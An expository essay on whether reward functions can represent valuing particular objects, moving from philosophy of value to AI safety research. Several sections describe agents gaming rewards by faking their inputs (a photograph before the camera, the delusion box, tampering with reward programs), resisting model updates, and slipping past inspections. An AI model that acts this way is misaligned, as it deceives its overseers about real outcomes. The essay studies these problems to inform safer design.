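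Penalizing the destruction of whatever exists also gives odd results after a swap. Nebel imagines that what seems to be the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* turns up, but is a fake by Averroes. He thinks we should destroy the fake if that would recover Aristotle's book. The penalty counts against this because the fake now exists and the original does not, while a reward tied to Aristotle's own book would count in favour of it.

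Samuel Scheffler bases the bias on people's attitudes instead. On his account, as Nebel presents it, valuing something involves seeing oneself as having reasons to treat it in certain ways, such as preserving it. It also involves attachment, which requires acquaintance. Nobody can be acquainted with a vase that doesn't exist yet, so the family cannot now value a future replacement as it values the heirloom, though it may later. A reward function that followed this account would have to track changes in the family's attachments. If the heirloom were lost and the family grew fond of another vase, the robot should guard the new one. But if the engineers reward the robot for guarding whatever the family is attached to, the robot can also earn the reward by getting the family attached to something sturdier.

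Nebel objects that people have reason to preserve many things they don't value. He doesn't value opera, but he thinks it would be wrong to let it disappear when he could easily prevent it, and he thinks the same of wild places nobody has ever seen. He proposes that some things are worth caring about for their own sake and can fare well or badly. We should preserve these things because preservation is good for them. But existing cannot be better for a thing than never existing, so we have no matching reason to create more of them. The proposal applies most clearly to people. Nebel is inclined to include sculptures and ecosystems, though he doesn't insist on it.

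If vases belong on the list, the engineers should subtract 1 for the loss of the heirloom and 0.01 for the loss of each existing replica, and give no reward for new ones. The robot then refuses the potter's offer, however many replicas he promises. But suppose there are already 101 replicas, and in a flood the robot can save either them or the heirloom. Losing the replicas would subtract 1.01 and losing the heirloom only 1, so the robot saves the replicas. Nebel's asymmetry rules out exchanging the heirloom for future copies but not for existing ones, so the family would still need a cap on the total penalty for losing replicas.

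### Things and states of affairs

All of these reward functions assign numbers to states of affairs, such as the vase being whole or the statue having been destroyed. Many philosophers think that value belongs to states of affairs. On this view, "Diana's dress is valuable for its own sake" means only that the existence of Diana's dress is an intrinsically valuable state of affairs. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that this gets the explanation backwards. If it is good that the dress exists, that is because the dress is valuable. They also doubt that people who treasure the dress must think the world is better for having it.

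They also object that nobody can say which state of affairs is supposed to be valuable. It might be the existence of the dress, or its continued existence given that it already exists. Or perhaps its continued existence is not good, but its ceasing to exist would be bad, or bad only if somebody destroyed it on purpose.

An engineer would have to choose among these, and the robot's behavior would depend on the choice. If she penalizes every breakage, the robot keeps the cat away from the vase. If she penalizes only deliberate destruction, the robot can let the cat knock the vase off the table. She can't work out which the family wants from "we love that vase", but they can answer if she asks about the cat.

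Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think people want to reduce the value of things to the value of states of affairs because they assume that to be valuable is to be a fitting object of preference. The two agree that preferences concern states of affairs, but deny that preferring is the only fitting response to something valuable. People also love, admire, respect, cherish and protect things themselves, such as a dress or a wilderness.

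This idea goes back to Brentano. According to PhilPapers, he was among the first to hold that an object or a state of affairs is good if and only if it is correct to love it, in a very wide sense of "love". He also took one thing to be better than another if it is correct to prefer it. Philosophers now call such theories fitting-attitude accounts. Chisholm, who brought Brentano's theory back to prominence, explained that Brentano wanted to secure the objectivity of ethics through the objects of emotions and desires rather than through a theory of practical reason.

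The correctness in Brentano's account is hard to find in a reward function. An engineer can write one function that assigns 1 to an intact heirloom vase and another that assigns 1 to an undisturbed heap of gravel. Both are valid reward functions, and no arithmetic will show that only one of them ranks things as it is correct to prefer them. A defender of rewards can reply that we should use that one, but the reasons for choosing it must come from outside the numbers, from whatever makes the vase worth loving. Whether this matters depends on what the reward function is for. If it is meant to record what the family prefers, it can do so whether or not the family is right.

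Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) raises a different difficulty, which is that people value things in many ways. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen report, she connects all value with attitudes to persons and things, such as love, respect and honour, and concludes that states of affairs have no ultimate value of their own. In one of her examples, a man is gravely ill, and the best way to express love for him may be to wish him a quick and merciful death, so loving him does not entail wanting him to go on existing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen instead allow that both things and states of affairs can have final value. They side with Marcia Baron, who thinks some values call for producing as much of something as possible, while others call for never violating it.

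Suppose a reward function adds 3 when a colleague is well and 3 when a painting is undamaged. Despite the equal numbers, people act differently out of respect than out of admiration. For example, they ask a colleague for permission before moving her, which would make no sense with a painting. So the engineers could add a penalty for moving the colleague without her consent, and a different one for hanging the painting in sunlight. They could also give a long and painful illness a lower number than a merciful death. With enough such entries, the rewards would make a robot treat the colleague as someone who respected her would, and the painting as someone who admired it would.

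### Rewriting an attitude as a ranking

Moral philosophers call the general version of this method consequentializing. In a 1993 passage that Brown quotes, James Dreier describes it as building whatever a moral theory considers relevant about an action into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If it forbids this absolutely, broken promises get a negative weight that takes priority over everything else. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the method works for any plausible theory. Dreier later gave the name Extensional Equivalence Thesis to a similar claim, that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdict on every act.

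Brown shows that the method has limits. He counts a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds on which the right options in every choice are those whose outcomes rank highest. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions.

One condition, agent neutrality, is that anyone facing the same set of outcomes is permitted to choose the same ones. Suppose two neighbours each own an heirloom vase, and each ought to save her own from a fire. Either woman could save either vase, but not both. They face the same two outcomes but ought to choose differently, so no single ranking can be right for both.

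Another is that there are no moral dilemmas, meaning situations in which every option is wrong. A man who has promised one aunt to save the vase and another to save the letters, and who can't save both, may do wrong whatever he does. But any complete ranking of a finite number of options puts at least one at the top.

Brown calls the remaining condition dominance. If one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the wrong one can never be right while the other is still available. Theories that ask only for results that are good enough violate this condition. Consider a theory that permits any option with at least 80 per cent of the well-being of the best one:

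| Available options (total well-being) | Minimum required | Right options |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100, 120 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 |

80 must rank below 100 in the first choice, because 80 is wrong and 100 is right, but the two must rank equally in the second.

These limits affect reward functions less than they affect consequentialism. Each neighbour's robot can have its own reward function, so the two functions can disagree without causing a problem. A reward can also depend on which options were available, if the state records them. The engineers could give a reward of 1 for every act that a theory permits and 0 for every act that it forbids. If the state includes everything the theory counts as relevant, and there is always a permitted option, the best policies in an endless task are the ones that never do anything wrong. Brown would not call this consequentialism,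 because if the goodness of an outcome varies with the alternatives, many different rankings fit the same choices, and none of them is *the* good. Dilemmas are harder to represent, even with rewards. In a dilemma every act gets 0, but some policy still ranks highest, and an ordering of policies cannot show that the highest-ranked one is wrong.

### The same choices for other reasons

A reward of 1 for every permitted act reproduces a moral theory's choices without representing anything the theory is about. This suggests that matching someone's choices is a weak test of whether a reward function represents what she values. Brown claims only that the choices match. He sets aside the objection from Anderson and others that consequentialism may get the verdicts right but the explanation backwards.

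Two tenants both turn down a better flat at the same rent, one because she loves her home and the other because of the cost of moving. A penalty for moving describes both. The penalty of 3 for destroying a statue has the same form, so it doesn't show that the robot cherishes the statue. A consequentializer can reply that we have looked at too few choices. If somebody offers to move both tenants for free, the one worried about the cost will accept and the other will not, and a reward function can record the difference.

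This is a good reply, and it probably covers most differences in people's reasons, but regret is harder to cover. Cohen argued that if something is valuable in itself, we have reason to regret its destruction, not only the loss of value. Suppose an accident destroys the vase, and the insurers replace it with something everyone agrees is finer. One brother grieves and the other is pleased. Neither has anything left to choose, though they may have differed in what they would have chosen beforehand. But the grief is a response to losing the vase, and even a complete list of choices would leave that out.

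Refusing to trade also involves more than declining every offer. A grandmother who won't sell her vase may not even ask what the dealer would pay, while the robot with the ceiling of 0.5 seems to compare 0.5 with 1 each time. However, a reward function only ranks policies and doesn't prescribe any calculation, so a policy of turning dealers away at the door could well have the highest return. Brown similarly treats consequentialism as a standard for right action, not a method for making decisions. There is still a dispute about why the refusal is right. Measured by the reward, it is right because selling would lead to a lower total, but the grandmother might say that totals are irrelevant.

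How much this matters depends on the purpose of the redescription. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three types of consequentializing and warns that many objections apply to only some of them. An engineer who wants the robot to make the same choices as the family can accept that the rewards leave out the family's reasons. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. A. Schroeder thinks the more important question is whether we should consequentialize a theory, even if we can.

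In *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, Hurley (2022) argues that some theories, such as Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics, can't be recast as consequentialist. Either the new ranking omits something that these theories count as relevant, and then it gives different verdicts, or it includes everything and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. Anyone who thinks that a good heir keeps the vase out of love, not vanity, faces the same choice. If the state has no entry for motives, the reward function gives the loving heir and the vain one the same reward for keeping the vase. An engineer can add an entry for "kept out of love" and assign it a reward of 1, but she then needs an account of what love for a vase is, and the reward function doesn't supply one.

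## Can a reward computed from observations be about the world behind them?

A reward function can be defined to give 1 for an intact heirloom vase and 0 for a replica. To train a robot, however, engineers need a program that computes these numbers. The program can only receive data, such as camera images, readings from a scale under the vase, and a log of the robot's movements.

### Same observations, same reward

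Let w be everything that happens in the house over a year, including events that no instrument picks up, and let o(w) be everything the reward program receives in that time. Whatever the program does with its inputs, its total reward is some function f of them:

R(w) = f(o(w))

Suppose that in w the heirloom stands on the table all year. In w′ it breaks during a power cut, and the embarrassed cousin has a perfect replica in its place before the lights come back on. The program receives the same inputs in both cases, so o(w) = o(w′), and therefore

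R(w) = f(o(w)) = f(o(w′)) = R(w′)

The proof makes no assumption about f, so a bigger neural network or a longer memory would still give both histories the same reward, even though the vase survived in only one.

Better instruments help if they can distinguish the two histories. If the replica is forty grams lighter, a scale will show the difference, and a camera with a battery would have filmed the cousin. Many families would accept a record that only an elaborate fraud could defeat. The program can also account for the chance of a swap in the reward itself. If 5 per cent of histories with these inputs contain a swap, it can give a reward of 0.95 every time, which is right on average.

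A reward computed from observations can be unreliable when the robot can influence those observations. Suppose the reward is 1 if the camera shows an intact vase at the end of the day, and 0 otherwise. The robot can earn the reward by guarding the vase from the cat, or by ignoring the cat and putting a photograph of the intact vase in front of the lens.

| Plan | Chance that the camera shows a whole vase | Chance that the vase is whole |
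|---|---|---|
| Guard the vase | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Place a picture before the camera | 0.99 | 0.1 |

The expected reward is 0.9 for guarding the vase and 0.99 for the picture, so the picture scores 0.09 higher, even though it lowers the vase's chance of survival by 0.8. If the reward depended on the vase's real condition, the expected reward would be 0.9 for guarding and 0.1 for the picture.

The camera reward works well when the robot can change the image only by changing what happens to the vase. The two columns then agree for every plan. Even when the picture is available, occasional inspections may be enough. If someone checks the camera with probability c, and the robot gets no reward when she finds a picture, the picture plan earns 0.99(1 − c). This is less than 0.9 when c is above about 0.091, so random checks about once every ten days would make guarding earn more. But the inspector's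 report is another input to the reward, and human judges also see only part of what happened.

### Controlling the evidence

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gave the problem a general form. Its agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history. No real computer could run AIXI. Every observation passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent, which can program the box to turn the observation into any other.

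If the reward arrives as part of the observation, the agent can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), since the agent can't earn more than 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore certainly better once

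P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The agent will use the box by the time P reaches about 0.91 if honest work earns 0.9, or about 0.67 if honest work earns only 0.5.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't help if it recognizes success by its observations. Ring and Orseau consider a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. For their goal-seeking agent, the value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. When faking success takes three steps and achieving it takes ten, the agent will use the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is greater than 1 in 128. A third agent, which earns utility for predicting its observations, would use the box to make them predictable.

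Every agent in the paper keeps using the box except the one that seeks knowledge, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has made up. This agent's utility also depends only on its history, so such a utility does not always favour self-deception. But a knowledge-seeking robot might well break the vase to find out what is inside.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and don't claim that their supporting arguments are full proofs. Their agents choose whatever plan maximizes expected utility, which a trained robot may not do, so they establish only which plans score highest under a given reward.

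### Rewarding the state of a model

Bill Hibbard's answer to the delusion box begins with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is satisfied because of what he believes, not because of anything he can see. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that artificial agents should evaluate the world in the same way. The agent first uses its history h of actions and observations to find the most probable model q of its environment. It then computes utility from the hidden states z in that model:

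u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u(h, z)

The sum covers every sequence of hidden states that the model allows. If the utility is 1 when the vase is whole and 0 when it is not, the sum is the probability that the vase is whole, given everything the robot has seen and done. This probability takes into account that the robot put up the picture, so the image doesn't count as evidence that the vase is whole. Guarding the vase now scores 0.9, and putting up the picture scores 0.1.

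Hibbard gave an example with three hidden on-off variables, which usually follow a fixed cycle but have a 1 per cent chance of a random change at each step. The agent observes two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever it sets a switch to match the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, but Hibbard proved that it won't, because its expected utility is its chance of guessing the third variable correctly, and it guesses worse when it can't see the other two. If the variables never changed at random, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe them.

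The vase robot gets no reward for guessing, but it also gains nothing on average by avoiding bad news. Suppose it puts the probability that the vase is whole at 0.9. If it looks, that probability has a 0.9 chance of rising to 1 and a 0.1 chance of falling to 0, so the average is still 0.9. Looking is useful if the robot can act on what it sees, for example by chasing the cat away.

The cousin's swap still goes undetected. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), points out that a utility based on a model is a function of the entire history, because the agent infers the model from that history. So two histories with the same actions and observations still get the same number. But the number is now an estimate of whether the vase is whole, and an estimate can be about the vase even when it is wrong. In the same way, a forecast of tomorrow's rain is about tomorrow's rain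 even though the forecaster has only today's readings. The identical-observations argument therefore shows that a reward based on observations will sometimes be wrong about the vase, but it doesn't show that the reward can't be about the vase.

An estimate is only as accurate as the model used to make it. On his web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a pizza drone that has a harmless goal but sets the pizza down on a highway because its map is faulty.

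The engineers also have to specify which part of the model represents the vase before the robot has learned the model. For chess they can write the model themselves, but for a house they might supply photographs and descriptions of the vase and hope that these match something in the model the robot learns. Hibbard admits that they may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking.

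### When the model changes

Even if the engineers find the vase in the robot's model, the robot may later replace that model with a better one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its first model is classical physics, which defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states in a model.

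He proposes translating each state s of the new model into the old one and giving it the utility U(φ(s)), where φ is the translation and U is the old utility function. A new state may have no exact counterpart, so φ can assign probabilities to several old states. To find φ, a program searches for translations in both directions that let each model predict the other's behavior and observations as closely as possible.

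De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and divided the middle cell about equally between the two inner cells of the old model. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and the other cells got 0, as one would hope.

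But the ends of the corridor are easy to match because the agent can see them. If its goal were instead to stand in the second of the five cells from the left, the same translation would give that cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell 0.503. Standing in the middle would then count as about half a success, although the original goal doesn't specify whether it should.

A preference for a particular thing is even harder to translate. De Blanc requires the translation φ to depend on the structure of the models, not on how the states are labelled. If the heirloom and the replica look the same and respond the same way to every push, a translation that swaps them fits as well as the correct one. After an update, the robot could start guarding the wrong vase without its predictions getting any worse. A visible chip in one of the vases would rule out the swapped translation.

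De Blanc notes that a goal defined by sensor readings avoids the crisis, because the sensors stay the same when the model changes. He still finds such goals unsatisfactory, since the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings. If the engineers base the reward on the camera image, it will still work after any change of model, but the robot can earn it by putting up a photograph. They can remove that incentive by basing the reward on the vase in the robot's model, though it may then reward the wrong thing when the model changes.

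### Tampering with the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes changing the program that computes the reward from changing the information that goes into it. In the main example, an agent moves around a grid pushing diamonds and rocks. Its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. In one variant, the agent can step on a tile that makes rocks count as +1, and its best policy is to step on the tile and collect both rocks and diamonds. In another, it can tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

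They look for such incentives by drawing diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the reward. Such a chain makes it possible for tampering to increase the reward, but whether it does depends on the probabilities and reward values.

An agent that evaluates its plans by its present reward function has no reason to rewrite that function just to collect more reward. Such a robot would gain nothing by changing the program to reward broken vases. It could still put up the photograph, because the present function gives the photograph a 1. If the robot also navigates with that camera, it has a reason not to cover the lens, because it couldn't see where it was going. It loses that reason if the reward program has a separate camera.

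One solution is to let the reward depend on the robot's actions as well as the images. If a fixed policy reliably does the job, the engineers can reward the robot only for as long as it has followed that policy. Everitt and colleagues point out that this has little practical use, because engineers who knew the policy could program it directly.

Their other solution builds on Hibbard's and computes the reward from the agent's beliefs. The reward program then has to read those beliefs correctly, and it may fail to after the agent's model is updated. One model might store 90 per cent confidence that the vase is whole as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A program that reads only the first number would then give a higher reward when the vase is probably broken. This is a small example of de Blanc's crisis. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that anticipates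 such changes may try to prevent updates to its model, while one that plans as if its present model will stay in use has no such incentive.

Beliefs can't contain information that the history lacks, but the reward can encourage the robot to gather more. The engineers could reward the robot only when the evidence is clear, for example when it has turned the vase over and shown the maker's mark. A forger who copies the mark can still fool the program.

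### Whose vase is it in whose model?

So far the family has known what it wants guarded, and only the robot's model has been in doubt. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, starts from people's own models. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, which are latent variables, features of the world that people infer from what they see and hear rather than observe directly. Like the man who wants his forest to survive, Wentworth wants people he will never meet to be happy, not just to seem happy to him.

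But a latent variable is part of a person's model and may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to the variables in a person's model, and to define "corresponds".

Suppose the family treasures "the vase great-grandmother brought from Lisbon", but the robot reads in her diary that she broke it in 1950 and quietly bought another. The robot can use the family's model, which contains a false belief, or its own, in which the heirloom they value is gone. The family may well want to keep the replacement, which has decades of family history, but no one can be sure until the family hears about the diary. A reward function written before the discovery can't settle whether to protect the replacement unless its designers foresaw the problem.

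Wentworth doesn't think all such variables are hopeless. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs in many places, and an alien could notice that examining one tree provides information about others. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem. Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model contains a latent variable that accounts for every connection between the observations, so once you know the variable, learning X₁ gives you no more information about X₂. The theorem concerns when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses.

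Alice can be sure if and only if she could work out her variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. To see why this is necessary, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his variable. He may do so because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by being told X₁ again. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁, and by the same reasoning a function of X₂. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition, at least approximately, since it can be worked out from any sizeable portion of the gas.

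Now let X₁ and X₂ be photographs of the vase from the left and the right. Both show the colour of the glaze, so colour passes this part of the test. Neither shows whether the vase is the heirloom or a perfect replica. So even if a robot predicts the photographs perfectly, the family has no guarantee that it has a variable for that difference. It may still have one, for instance because it saw the cousin make the swap.

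Other recent work makes stronger assumptions or offers weaker guarantees. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that a linear function can translate a very capable AI's features exactly into a person's. Such a translation would help a great deal, but assuming it exists also assumes the correspondence that Wentworth was asking about. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) proposes an "alignment map" that puts one subject's representation of the world into a form another can process, but it doesn't guarantee that the two will agree.

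### Correct rewards and useful ones

In a simulator, the reward program can read the state of the world directly from the computer's memory. In the simplest version of the diamond example, it counts the diamonds actually in the goal area, whatever the agent sees. In a simulated house, it can check the condition of vase 1 even when the camera images are identical. The cousin's swap then lowers the reward, and putting up the photograph earns 0.1.

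The robot still acts on what it observes. If it doesn't notice a swap, it will treat the replica as it would have treated the heirloom. Correct rewards can therefore only teach it to prevent swaps, for example by staying next to the vase during a power cut. The engineers must also hope that a robot that has learned to guard an entry in a computer's memory will guard a clay vase in a house.

Perhaps the reward doesn't have to be correct in every case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, argued that nobody knows a function of webcam input that is high only in worlds that are safe for the people outside the webcam's view. This is the identical-observations argument with higher stakes. In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, Alex Turner replies that this is not very relevant. He sees reward as a way to update a system, not as the system's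 goal, so the reward doesn't have to be safe to maximize. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat helps even though lifting the paws isn't the behavior she ultimately wants. Turner adds that nobody knows how to make a trained system care about its sensor readings either.

The vase robot shows how Turner could be right. Suppose no photograph is ever within reach during training, so every camera-based reward is correct. A robot that learns to guard the vase then earns as much reward as one that learns to preserve the image. Training could therefore produce the first robot even if the reward calculation can't distinguish a vase from a picture of one. But, as with the heirloom and the hall table, equal rewards don't determine which robot the engineers get. That depends on other things, such as what the system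 learned earlier or which solutions its learning algorithm tends to find. Turner notes that people have reward systems in their brains and still value things other than reward. This is evidence that such learning can happen, though he grants that brains and AI systems differ in design and training.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats the training data as part of the proxy for what people want, along with the loss function, which measures the system's errors. The choice of training situations matters a great deal for the camera reward. If the robot tries the photograph in even a few training episodes, those episodes receive 0.99 on average and episodes without it receive 0.9, so the updates will tend to favour the photograph. Turner's reply therefore works best when the image matches the vase throughout training, or when somebody catches the exceptions. Neither condition is met if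 the robot goes on learning in the family's house, with a drawer full of old photographs in the hall.

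## What is left of the object when the reward is learned from human choices?

A camera can't distinguish the heirloom from a perfect replica, but the family knows which vase it cares about. Preference training seems to use this knowledge, because people's choices determine the reward. Suppose the family asks a language model, its household assistant, how to pack the vase for a move. The engineers want the assistant's advice to keep the vase intact, and they have hired judges to compare its answers.

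### From a choice to a score

The assistant writes two answers. One recommends soft paper and a padded box, and the other recommends a towel and the boot of the car. A judge reads both and picks the one with the box. The engineers keep the question x, the chosen answer y₁ and the rejected answer y₂.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out what usually happens next. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for an answer, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a judge prefers the first answer as

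P(y₁ over y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂))

Dividing through by the first term gives 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99 per cent.

The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Its error on each recorded choice is −log of the probability it gave to the answer the judge picked. If it scored the chosen answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the error is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the error is 1.31. Training reduces this error by raising the score of the chosen answer relative to the other.

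Adding 5 to both scores makes them 7 and 6, and the probability is still 73 per cent. The engineers could add a different amount for every question without changing any prediction. The comparisons therefore don't show whether an answer is good in absolute terms. A judge who thinks both pieces of advice would destroy the vase still has to pick one, and her choice looks the same in the data as a choice between two excellent answers.

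### From a score to a policy

When engineers train the language model on these scores, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, partly because the reward model is accurate only on texts like those it has seen. A number β sets the size of the penalty, and the best policy under this objective is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model recommended only the box and the towel, equally often. If the box scores 2 and the towel scores 1, the trained model recommends the box 73 per cent of the time when β = 1, and more than 99.99 per cent of the time when β = 0.1. A mild majority among the judges can therefore lead the assistant to recommend the same thing almost every time.

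Direct preference optimization, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. It solves the same equation for the score:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. Engineers can put the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model's own probabilities until they fit the judges' choices. For example, if β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the box and halved that of the towel, the difference in score is log 4. Under the formula, this means that 80 per cent of judges prefer the box. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the comparison with the original model also serves as the penalty.

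Direct preference optimization trains a language model on human choices without a separate reward model. But Rafailov and colleagues show that it fits the same statistical model of choice as methods that use one, with a score implicit in the language model's probabilities. So removing the explicit reward doesn't recover anything that the judges' choices left out.

### Texts about a vase

Suppose the cat has broken the vase, and the family asks whether the vase is all right. A judge in an office compares two answers, "Yes, it's on the hall table" and "I haven't been able to check since noon", and picks the first because it is clear and reassuring. The reward model receives only the question and the answer, so it gives the first answer the same score whether the vase is whole or broken. The argument about identical observations therefore applies to text as well as to camera images. If the judge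 looked in the hall, her choices would be more accurate, but the reward model could use what she saw only if the engineers added it to the input.

Packing advice is less vulnerable to this problem, because its quality depends mostly on general facts about boxes and porcelain. A reward model built from a language model may have learned such facts and may score advice by estimating what would happen to a vase. But the score could also depend on length and formatting, if the answers the judges preferred happened to be long and tidy.

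The choices also don't record the judges' reasons. Suppose one judge goes only by accuracy and another only by kindness. If one answer rates 2 for both qualities and its rival rates 1 for both, each judge prefers the higher-rated answer with a probability of 73 per cent. If they instead compare a blunt truth, rated 2 for accuracy and 1 for kindness, with a soothing falsehood that has the ratings reversed, the first judge picks the truth 73 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent. Comparisons like this can separate the two motives, but someone has to think to include them, and long texts differ in many ways at once.

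*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. A user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both answers politely asked what this meant. The judge preferred the longer one, and her written reasons concerned tone. The shorter answer had asked the user to rephrase "in English", which seemed dismissive. Someone who saw only her choice might have assumed she preferred the longer answer for its thoroughness, since it named the words it couldn't interpret, and trained the model to be long-winded.

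### Many judges, one score

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the standard she applies. The paper also proves what happens to hidden context when engineers fit scores in the usual way.

Suppose 60 per cent of judges rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The table shows the percentage of judges who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column.

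| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

With unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores always rank answers by this average. This is also the ranking given by the Borda count, a voting rule that awards candidates points for their place on each ballot. If we set C's score at 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The reward model predicts that 58 per cent of judges prefer B to A, although only 40 per cent do.

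B may be a reasonable compromise, since it is nobody's last choice and 40 per cent of the judges put A last. But A would have scored higher than B if the engineers had left C out of the comparisons. The majority can also make A win by falsely ranking C above B, which lowers B's average to 40.

Intensity of preference also disappears, because a choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose 80 such users each lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, and 20 poorer users each gain 50. Mentioning the grant does far more good than harm, but 80 per cent of the comparisons go against it. They prove that no method can recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone in every such case.

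They also trained reward models on a public dataset in which half the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness. They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful response in 52.4 per cent of cases. One trained only on harmlessness did so in 3.7 per cent, but it was no better than chance at recognizing helpful answers. A model trained on all the comparisons preferred the harmful response in 25.1 per cent. Its scores traded helpfulness off against harmlessness, and the data did not record which standard each judge had used.

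Their remedy gives every answer a range of possible scores, and a wide range indicates that judges may have used different standards. Ranking answers by the low end of the range reduced the preference for harmful responses to 13.4 per cent in the better version, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The range is useful for finding answers that judges disagree about, but an engineer still has to read those answers to find out what the disagreement is.

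### What the judge thought she saw

Even a single judge with constant standards can approve of the wrong thing. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it were holding it. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré discuss this case in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They suggest that if the engineers know a judge believed the hand was holding the ball, they can count her approval in favour of grasping.

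Their model describes events by a list of features. Let aᵢ be the degree to which feature i is really present, bᵢ the degree to which the judge believes it is, and wᵢ how much she likes it. The true value of what happened and the value she reports are then

G = Σ aᵢwᵢ and F = Σ bᵢwᵢ

One of their examples concerns a judge who reviews computer programs and overlooks a security hole. Suppose she gives a working program 2 and would subtract 10 for a hole. A program that works but has a hole is worth −8 to her, but she misses the hole and reports 2. If she never notices a hole, her reports are compatible with any weight for holes, even a positive one. If she does notice the hole in another working program and reports −8, the engineers can work out that she subtracts 10 for a hole. They can then correct the value of the earlier program too, although she still hasn't seen what is wrong with it.

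Lang and Forré prove a general condition for this to work. The reports determine the value of every possible course of events if the true feature list of each one is a weighted sum of lists that the judge believed on some occasion. If nothing is known in advance about how much the judge values each feature, this condition is also necessary. Prior knowledge can make up for missing observations. In another of their examples, a child rates stories with four relevant features, so four suitably varied stories are normally needed. Three can be enough if the engineers already know that she dislikes moral lessons exactly as much as she likes scary scenes.

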